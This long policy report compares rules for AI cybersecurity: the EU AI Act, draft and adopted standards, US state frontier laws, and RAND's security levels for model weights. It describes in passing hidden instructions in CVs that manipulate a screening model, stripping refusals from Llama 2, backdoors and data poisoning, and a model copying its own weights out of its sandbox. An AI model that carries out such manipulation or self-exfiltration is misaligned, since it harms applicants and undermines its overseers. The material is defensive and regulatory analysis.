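| Model flaws | Review the design | Test for faulty behaviour | Switch off the affected function | Release a corrected version | Limit use to conditions where the model works |

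"Model flaws" are weaknesses rather than attacks, but Article 15 lists them alongside the attacks, and the draft follows it.

The grid has no row for indirect prompt injection, the type of attack that the hidden instructions in the CV example illustrate. The draft defines the term but covers "threats related to generative AI models" in a separate clause after the grid. That clause takes up parts of two pages, while the grid fills about eleven. The draft's definition of model evasion is still broad enough to include an attacker who changes how a system behaves on a particular input, so a careful provider could apply all five tasks to prompt injection, though the draft's structure does not require this.

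After taking the measures, the provider tests the system and repeats the tests at certain points in the system's life. The last step is documentation, which covers every earlier step and the instructions for use. The employer can learn about the remaining risk from those instructions.

### Two limits of the draft

The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it does not cover the servers on which the CV system runs. It also lists no "normative references", meaning other documents that a provider must follow to conform. A provider could therefore carry out every step and conform to the standard, yet breach Article 15 by storing the applications on a server with a default password.

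The other limit covers techniques that are "not reasonably attainable". A provider can use an alternative if it justifies this in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because some defences do not exist for every kind of model, and a company that builds on someone else's model cannot retrain it. A rigid list would either exclude these companies from the market or encourage them to adopt measures that do nothing.

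The drawback is that the provider judges its own justification. Under the Act, providers of recruitment software assess their own conformity without an outside body, so an authority may not read the justification until something has gone wrong. The principle also appears in the introduction, which in European standards normally contains no requirements, so it is uncertain how much weight it carries against a clause in the main text.

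### When following a standard counts as obeying the law

The Commission reviews a finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and the citation creates the presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation.

Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a system that follows the cited standard meets the Act's requirements only as far as the standard covers them, and they can rebut this presumption with evidence. They can also demand corrections to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Providers can prove compliance without following the standard, but they then have to persuade the authority that their measures are good enough.

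The presumption from prEN 18282 would therefore cover less than the draft's title, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, suggests. An annex sets out which requirements of the Act the draft aims to cover, and the draft's stated objective is to support Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks. If the Commission cites the draft in its present form, the presumption will cover the CV system provider's defences against hidden instructions but not its servers.

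As of December 2026, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. According to the draft's catalogue entry, it was due to reach the comment stage in August 2025 but did so on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. In Germany, the public could comment on the draft until 15 July. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, and the Commission cannot cite the standard before then.

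A companion standard gives an idea of how long citation in the Official Journal takes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the standard, the first written to support the AI Act, had been published. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, 76 days later, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. If the cybersecurity standard appears on schedule and takes equally long, it will be cited at the end of March 2027, about eight months before recruitment software has to comply. The companion standard covers quality management systems, so it does not help anyone decide how many hidden instructions may succeed.

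The timing matters even more to some manufacturers of regulated products, because certain product laws let them avoid an outside assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a cited cybersecurity standard or such a specification, it has to pay for an outside assessment. A standard that leaves out conventional cybersecurity may not be enough either.

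This gives the people who draft standards considerable influence over what "appropriate" means. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has called for more openness in the drafting. Money also affects who can take part. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions an EU programme that has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts.

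### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act offers a second way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must both meet that Act's essential requirements. The EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The European Union copied this rule into Article 42 of the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find.

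A recital to the amending regulation explains that the rule applies only "in so far as" the declaration covers Article 15's requirements. If the provider of the CV system declares that it encrypts the applications and supplies updates, but does not address manipulated inputs, the declaration does not show that it has met its duty to defend against hidden instructions. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness. It can save a provider from documenting the same measures twice, but someone still has to work out what Article 15 requires.

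The Cyber Resilience Act does not supply the missing figure, because it too requires an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the risk assessment makes this applicable. A provider who has measured a 2% success rate for hidden instructions knows of a vulnerability that applicants can exploit. Read strictly, the requirement could keep most software built on language models off the market, so authorities will probably have to allow some remaining risk.

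Many high-risk systems cannot use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules. It covers software that customers install and cloud services that support a product's functions. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the remote management of a smart lock as an example of such a service. A CV-screening service that employers use only through a website probably falls outside the Act.

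The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply nine days earlier for recruitment software and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and almost eight months later for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The supporting standards are also incomplete. The European Commission reports that the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which contains general principles for managing security over a product's life, appeared on 18 November 2026. More than 30 others are in preparation. Once they exist, the two routes could complement each other, because the Cyber Resilience Act's standards cover the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out.

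### The British code and ETSI's baseline

prEN 18282 derives the measures from an analysis of each system. The British government's code of practice and the ETSI standard that grew out of it start instead from a list that applies to everyone. Both contain 13 principles, arranged by the phases of a system's life. ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

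Under each principle are numbered provisions. A provision with "shall" is a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and one with "should" is a recommendation. A count of the provisions in the text by ETSI gives these totals:

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 1 | 4 | 1 |
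| Maintenance | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 49 | 23 |

About two thirds of the provisions contain a requirement, but in the maintenance phase most are recommendations. For example, the operator of the CV system must log what the system and its users do, but is only advised to analyse those logs for signs of an attack. This leniency is odd, because applicants will keep trying new wordings for as long as the system is in use.

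A fixed list takes less work to follow than a full analysis, and a customer can check it more easily. A small firm, for example, does not have to work out for itself that it needs an inventory of its assets. But many items on the list are open-ended. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential weights, and operators must consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", among other things, when choosing controls. An employer willing to risk interviewing unsuitable candidates could therefore accept all 50 changed rankings and still conform.

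ETSI also requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. This duty applies regardless of anyone's risk tolerance. The recruiters would therefore learn that some applicants can manipulate the ranking, and could read the highest-ranked CVs with more suspicion. The rejected applicants would not necessarily be told, because they do not use the system themselves.

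### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, builds on the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, which American organisations already use. The framework groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the draft adds AI-specific considerations and proposes one of three priority levels, so a company that already uses the framework can see which parts of its existing programme need attention first. The profile describes the results to aim for and lets organisations choose the measures.

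NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls from which federal agencies must select. An agency first decides whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause low, moderate or high harm. This rating determines a baseline set of controls, and an overlay then adds, removes or adjusts controls for a particular technology. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

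This method gets closer to a definite list than Article 15 does, because the rating leads to named controls. But many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The control on failed logins, for instance, requires a limit on consecutive attempts and leaves the number to the organisation. A similar control for hidden instructions would presumably leave the acceptable success rate blank.

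Private companies can use the profile and the overlays voluntarily, and neither gives them a presumption like the European one. Following a recognised method can still help a company argue in an American court or before a regulator that its security was reasonable.

### State of the art, reasonableness and proportionality

The tests that laws use to judge a level of security can lead to different answers for the same system.

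A test based on the state of the art compares a system with what is technically possible. German law distinguishes three levels. The lowest is the generally accepted rules of technology, which most practitioners already follow. Next is the state of the art, meaning advanced methods that have proved workable. The highest is the state of science and technology, which includes the latest research. The AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which seems to fall between the lower two. A CV system in which hidden instructions succeed 20% of the time would probably fail this test if competing systems held the rate to 2%. It might pass if every product on the market were at 20%, although just as many honest applicants would lose their places.

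A test of reasonableness usually takes cost into account. American courts often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand: a precaution is due if its burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose a provider faces 250 manipulation attempts a month, and a filter costing €9,000 a month lowers their success rate from 20% to 2%. The filter prevents 45 changed rankings at €200 each, so it is due if a changed ranking causes a loss of more than €200. Spending another €9,000 a month to lower the rate from 2% to 0.2% would prevent only 4.5 more changes, at €2,000 each. A reasonable provider may therefore stop at some point, but the formula can't determine where, because there is no agreed monetary value for an honest applicant's lost interview.

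Proportionality tests, such as the one in Article 32 of the GDPR, compare the effort of securing a system with the risk or with the purpose of the protection. Unlike Article 32, Article 15 of the AI Act does not mention cost, and the Act's rule on risk management requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Providers therefore have less room under the AI Act than under the GDPR to argue that a measure is too expensive.

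The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft partly restores that leeway. It describes the aim as "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation", and the phrase "not reasonably attainable" could cover a measure that is available but expensive. A technical committee would then have softened a choice the legislators made. The Commission can prevent this by asking for changes or by excluding parts of the standard when citing it.

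EU legislators have been more precise elsewhere. In 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. According to a recital, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider who installs the usual filter therefore also has to show that it works. Article 15 has no comparable explanation, and even if it did, "sufficiently" would still need a figure.

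### Who decides whether five is acceptable

For the CV system, the AI Act lets the provider decide, within limits. Article 9, on risk management, requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The provider therefore cannot measure a rate of 2% and then make 2% its target. But it can choose a lenient threshold beforehand, and an authority that disagrees has no official figure to compare it with.

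The scope of prEN 18282 refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long and has to cover every kind of high-risk system, from CV screening to medical devices. A clause like this can describe how providers should set a threshold, but it has little room to specify the thresholds.

The way a provider presents the figure also affects how acceptable it looks. Five changed rankings are 0.01% of 50,000 applications. If the employer interviews the top 500 applicants and all five successful attackers are among them, the attackers make up 1% of the shortlist. Fifty would make up 10%. The share of the shortlist is the better measure because each attacker on it takes a place from an honest applicant.

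Five is also only an average. If the 250 attempts succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 250 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2.2, and between three and seven attempts will succeed in roughly three months out of four. But real attempts are not independent. Suppose the provider tests 100 different wordings and two of them work every time. The measured success rate is 2%, but if half of the 250 applicants copy one of those two wordings from a website, 125 rankings change. A threshold for the average wording therefore offers little protection unless the provider also limits the damage from the most effective one.

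It is possible to set a fixed numerical limit on how often attacks on an AI system succeed. Google's rules for Android phones reserve the strongest class of fingerprint and face unlocking for systems that fakes fool in no more than 7% of attempts. Google can set this figure because the task is the same on every phone and laboratories can repeat the test. Recruitment systems vary more, and a published limit might encourage providers to do no better than it requires. Even so, a regulator could limit the share of shortlist places obtained through manipulation and revise the limit each year, so that providers would not each have to invent their own.

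## Controlling access to models and their weights

If applicants manipulate a CV-screening system, the provider can fix the weakness and run the applications again. But it cannot undo the theft of the model's weights. The stolen copy runs without the provider's servers, so changing passwords and closing accounts does not disable it. The provider may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

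A stolen model also loses much of its protection against misuse. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a stolen copy. A thief can also use further training to undo any training the developer gave the model to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 researchers removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Weights can also leak without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later they were circulating on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model that the customer had received legitimately.

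### How developers protect weights

Authentication checks that people are who they claim to be. With multi-factor authentication, a thief who has an employee's password still needs a second proof, such as a physical security key. Least privilege means each person and program can access only what their work requires. Most researchers need to send a model questions and read its answers, which doesn't require access to the weights file.

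The risk to a model's weights grows with the number of people who can access them. As a rough illustration, suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. With five people, it is about 5%.

Encryption at rest makes a stored file unreadable without the key, so a stolen disk is useless by itself. But chips can't ordinarily compute with encrypted weights, so the system has to decrypt them whenever the model runs. Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, is meant to protect the weights during that time. The processor sets aside an area of encrypted memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the hardware issues a signed statement identifying the software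 in that area. A separate key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only to approved software, so a dishonest technician at a cloud company who starts an altered program receives no key.

Confidential computing offers weaker protection against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the processors it relies on, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker has to attach a device to the server's memory, so confidential computing still depends on physical security.

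Limiting outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about nine days. A text service can work under this cap, which allows 4.5 gigabytes an hour, because a million answers of four kilobytes each total four gigabytes. If customers' answers use four gigabytes an hour, a thief who stays within the remaining half gigabyte needs 83 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten this to three weeks but make the model somewhat worse. The cap gives the developer time to notice the theft, but it does nothing against someone who carries out a disk.

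Developers can also keep weights on hardware with no internet connection. This suits a model still in training better than one that has to answer customers. As a compromise, developers can place the weights on machines that accept only questions and return only answers, through a single interface that the security team has examined closely.

Insiders are harder to stop because they need some access to do their jobs. According to American prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding pasted confidential material on the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case did not concern weights, which are too large for a notes application, but it shows how an employee can avoid controls that look for copied files. Developers respond with background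 checks, alerts for unusual copying and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

None of this stops a customer from imitating a model through its answers, which requires different defences.

### Three American laws with the same clause

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their rule on weights applies only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore train an equally powerful model without being subject to the rule.

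*California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, requires these developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The same clause appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

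The American clause covers "internal or external parties", which clearly includes employees, whereas Article 15 of the EU AI Act refers to "unauthorised third parties". But the American clause is limited to modification or transfer of the weights, so it does not apply to someone who uses a stolen staff account to query an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

None of the three laws sets a level of protection. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights, while another promises "access controls suited to the risk". If an engineer at the first company copies the weights alone, the company has breached its framework and can face a civil penalty, even if the copy never leaves the company. The same act may not breach the second company's framework, so the laws give cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

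New York's version partly corrects this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they "approach" it. In all three states, a developer can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, even to weaken it, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The public may also learn little from the published text. Developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is sensible because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker, but it leaves customers and researchers unable to judge the part of the framework that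 covers weights. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and those auditors will see the full text.

American legislators have considered a stricter duty. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in the original RAISE Act in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, the governor signed that text in December 2025 but had negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amended law replaces the requirement with a duty to describe protections.

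The weaker duty does make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks, though not consistently. The state's law now holds them to those frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. In New York, the office that administers the Act can also demand more information, since the New York State Senate's text says it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That wording offers little basis for requiring a minimum level of security, so a company with modest security plans can still comply by describing them accurately.

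### When the Illinois duty starts

Illinois law does not require large developers to publish how they secure model weights until 1 January 2028. Commentators give both 2027 and 2028 because the Act has more than one starting date. Section 99 brings it into force on 1 January 2027, but section 10(a), which contains the framework duty and the clause on weights, opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028", and the specific date prevails. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, separates the dates in the same way. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, but this covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

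The Illinois Act's later date makes little practical difference, because a developer it covers will normally have published a framework for California already. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states.

A large developer may even be answerable in Illinois before 2028 for the framework it wrote for California. The Act's section on penalties, which has no later starting date, applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the Act's definition of a framework is not limited to those that Illinois requires. Illinois's attorney general could therefore argue in 2027 that a developer had broken its California framework. A court might reject this argument because the legislature deliberately postponed the duty.

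### The European duty and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers to achieve a result, not just describe their practice. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. The recital on this duty, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

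Unlike Article 15, Article 55 already applies. It has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until a harmonised standard is available, providers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply, or they can show in other ways that their protection is adequate. Most of the large American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

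Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code, a signatory sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its measures should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The signatory then implements measures from an appendix with 25 objectives, each paired with at least one method.

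Six of the objectives concern stored and running copies of unreleased weights. Signatories keep a register of every device that holds a copy, and they set alerts for copying to devices the company does not manage. They encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory. They use confidential computing "as appropriate" and restrict entry to data centres. Other measures limit who and what can access the weights through software. Signatories must check these permissions at least every six months.

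The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, as well as training in how to recognise and report insider threats. It also treats the model as a possible insider, so signatories must run models in sandboxes (closed-off environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. The American laws address models that circumvent oversight in a separate item of the framework, and do not specify whether a model can be an "internal party".

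A signatory can replace a listed method with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report also covers the Security Goal and the measures taken to meet it. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It can therefore read details that a Californian company may redact from its public framework.

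The Code still leaves the level of security partly to the developer. It does not explicitly require protection against foreign intelligence services, and a company might claim that it does not expect them to attack, though a leading developer would find this hard to defend. The Code also limits the developer's choice by allowing signatories to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks, including those from theft, are acceptable. If the security is too weak, the company has to improve it or hold the model back. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, could shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide.

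| Rule | Start of the duty to protect or describe | Who owes it | What it requires | Who can read the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Describe and follow their own practice | The public, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | The same, described "in detail" | The public, with redactions |
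| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California | The public, with redactions; auditors, in full |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, for new models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Adequate" protection | The AI Office, if the provider follows the Code |

### RAND's five levels

The Code requires signatories to report how far their measures align with international standards or guidance. Its one example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. The report proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a developer could probably stop.

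| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
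| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels describe security by which attackers it should stop, which is more definite than asking whether it is adequate. A developer that aims for level three accepts that a determined state could probably steal its model. The levels also help match protection to danger, so that a model able to help design weapons needs a higher level than one that writes advertisements.

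RAND's security levels are a less reliable guide to how secure a company is. The measures listed for each level were expert estimates of what would be enough, and a company could adopt them all and still have an unnoticed flaw. The attacker budgets also date from 2024. AI tools have since made some skilled hacking work cheaper, so an attacker with $10,000 can probably attempt more now than the table implies.

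The third draft of the EU's Code, from March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's level three or an equivalent. The final version, from July, replaced this requirement with a Security Goal that each company sets for itself. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had said publicly about their practices. Because the comparison relies on public statements, it cannot show whether an intruder could get in.

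Developers' statements in 2025 suggest that they could not yet protect their models against capable states. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing traffic. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but it did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had also excluded insiders with exceptional skills or state backing from the standard's scope. The standard resembles RAND's level three, but it leaves out some of the insiders whom that level should stop.

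Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its safety framework of February 2025. It recommended that the industry apply level two to models that could substantially help with cyberattacks, and level four to models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations did not describe what Google itself had achieved. The company argued that much of the benefit of such measures depends on other developers adopting them too, since a thief can target the least protected of several similar models.

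*AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave a lower outside estimate. It placed its fictional leading company at level two and described it as working towards level three. Kokotajlo and his colleagues relied on their knowledge of the industry, not on an inspection. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that level five was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

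There is little evidence on this point, and better evidence would be difficult to collect. A company can hire attackers to test its defences, but it can't hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate a major state. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence that its defences work, because successful spies try to avoid detection.

### Published weights

The rules on theft do not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The American clause covers only "unreleased" weights, and the Code's security commitment ends once the weights are publicly available or the developer has securely deleted them. A model that customers can use only through a website still has unreleased weights, even though it is on the market.

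A duty to prevent the transfer of published weights would amount to a ban on publishing them, and legislators have mostly avoided imposing one. Open models let hospitals process patient records on their own machines, let researchers look for hidden behaviour that outsiders cannot examine in a closed model, and help smaller companies compete. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Department of Commerce, concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead.

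Critics reply that if the theft of a model would create an unacceptable risk, so would its publication, because in both cases anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model if someone discovers a dangerous ability. The rules partly address this argument. Under the American laws, making a frontier model available for copying counts as deployment, so a large developer has to consider catastrophic risks when deciding whether to publish one. The Code requires safety measures that suit the way the developer releases the model, such as withholding the weights at first and gradually widening access.

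The Code exempts a closed model from its security commitment if anyone can download at least one more capable model, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little. More closed models will qualify as open models improve. But a weaker model may still be worth stealing if it has been adapted with confidential data, and an attacker who secretly alters its weights can harm its users however good the free alternatives are. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption.

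Responsibility is less clear once someone else modifies a published model. A draft of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have freed the original developer from responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated people. Those people would have become frontier developers if they met the definition for the new version. The enacted law omits both provisions. It counts the original training and later changes towards the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but does not specify whether a company that slightly adjusts someone else's model must count the computing power already used to develop it.

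Securing an open model mainly means protecting its integrity and availability, because its weights are public. Before publication, the developer still has to protect the weights so that it can finish testing and choose when to release them. When it publishes them, it can provide a cryptographic hash so that users can check that their copies are unaltered. It can later warn users about weaknesses but cannot make them install a corrected version. Deployers have to secure the servers on which they run the model, and any weights they have adapted with their own data may need as much secrecy as those of a closed model.

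Developers can also try to make models less dangerous before publishing them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. Refusal training offers far less resistance. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents can supply the missing knowledge that way.

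## Securing training data, bought-in models and other components

A developer who removes texts on biological threats from training data knows what to look for. Material that an attacker has planted and made to look ordinary is harder to find, especially if it arrives inside a component the developer bought or downloaded.

Suppose a company builds a CV-screening system but makes very little of it itself. It starts with a free language model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 old applications, labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable", supplied by a contractor. The engineers use dozens of open-source software libraries, and the finished system looks up job descriptions in a retrieval store.

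### Where tampering can enter

The free model's developer probably trained it on text scraped (copied by software) from the web, where anyone can publish a page. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), that would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset.

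A dishonest worker at the labelling contractor could also put false labels on genuine CVs, for example by marking every applicant from one university as suitable. Souly and colleagues accept that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but note that researchers have studied the practicality of doing so less than that of web poisoning.

A downloaded model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a program loads it. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, calls this a "model deserialization attack". Some older file formats allow this attack, while newer ones store only the model's numerical parameters.

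Attackers can compromise the software libraries in an AI system, as they can in any other program. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could receive the attacker's package, which copied files from their machines. Such attacks can do more harm to AI developers than to most others, because their libraries often run next to sensitive training data, according to *Development-time threats*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP.

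A retrieval store needs protection for as long as the system runs, because anyone who can edit a job description in it can influence the ranking without changing the model. Systems that keep learning from their users need the same ongoing protection, because part of their training data sits in the running system.

### From records of origin to clean retraining

A provenance record shows where each item came from and when and how the company obtained it. If someone reports in June that an attacker altered a careers website in February, the company can check whether it copied pages from that site after the change.

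The next step is to check that files arrived intact, for instance by comparing their cryptographic hashes with the published ones. But an attacker who controls the download site can replace both a file and its published hash. A digital signature offers more protection because the publisher creates it with a secret key, which the attacker would also have to steal. Neither check helps if the publisher is the attacker, because a poisoned model would then arrive with a matching hash and a valid signature.

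Screening means searching the data for signs of tampering, such as near-identical documents or labels that contradict those of similar examples. The company could have a second person relabel 500 of the 20,000 applications without seeing the original labels. If the dishonest worker falsified 200 labels, the sample will contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. But honest people also disagree about applicants, so five odd labels may not look suspicious unless they all concern the same university.

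Versioning means keeping dated copies of datasets, models and system prompts. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every library and model in the system with its version number. When researchers discover a malicious release of a library, the company can search the inventory instead of every machine.

These records let the company return to the last version from before the tampering, remove the suspect items and train again. A small firm may be able to repeat its fine-tuning in a few hours, but the developer of the underlying model might have to repeat months of work. Large developers therefore have a strong reason to try quicker repairs, such as further training on clean data, even though backdoors can survive them.

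### What the European standards require

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, covers most of these steps. Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The stated reason is that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. However, the standard recommends, but does not require, recording each page's address and the time of collection. A developer could therefore conform with an entry such as "public web pages, 2025", which would be useless for checking a report about a particular page.

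Developers and operators must assess the AI-specific risks of each external component and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An operator may choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but must justify the choice in writing, add controls that reduce the risk and share the documentation with end-users. Developers, operators and those who control the data must also have tools to authenticate their assets and manage versions. The ability to restore a "known good state" is recommended but not required.

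prEN 18282 has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each covering its five tasks from prevention to control, and another on testing resistance to poisoning. Its definition of model poisoning is wider than the wording of the AI Act. Article 15 refers to pre-trained components, whereas CEN-CENELEC also includes tampering with a model's parameters, its architecture or the training process. An employee who secretly changes the training program would fit this definition, although Article 15 may not cover insiders.

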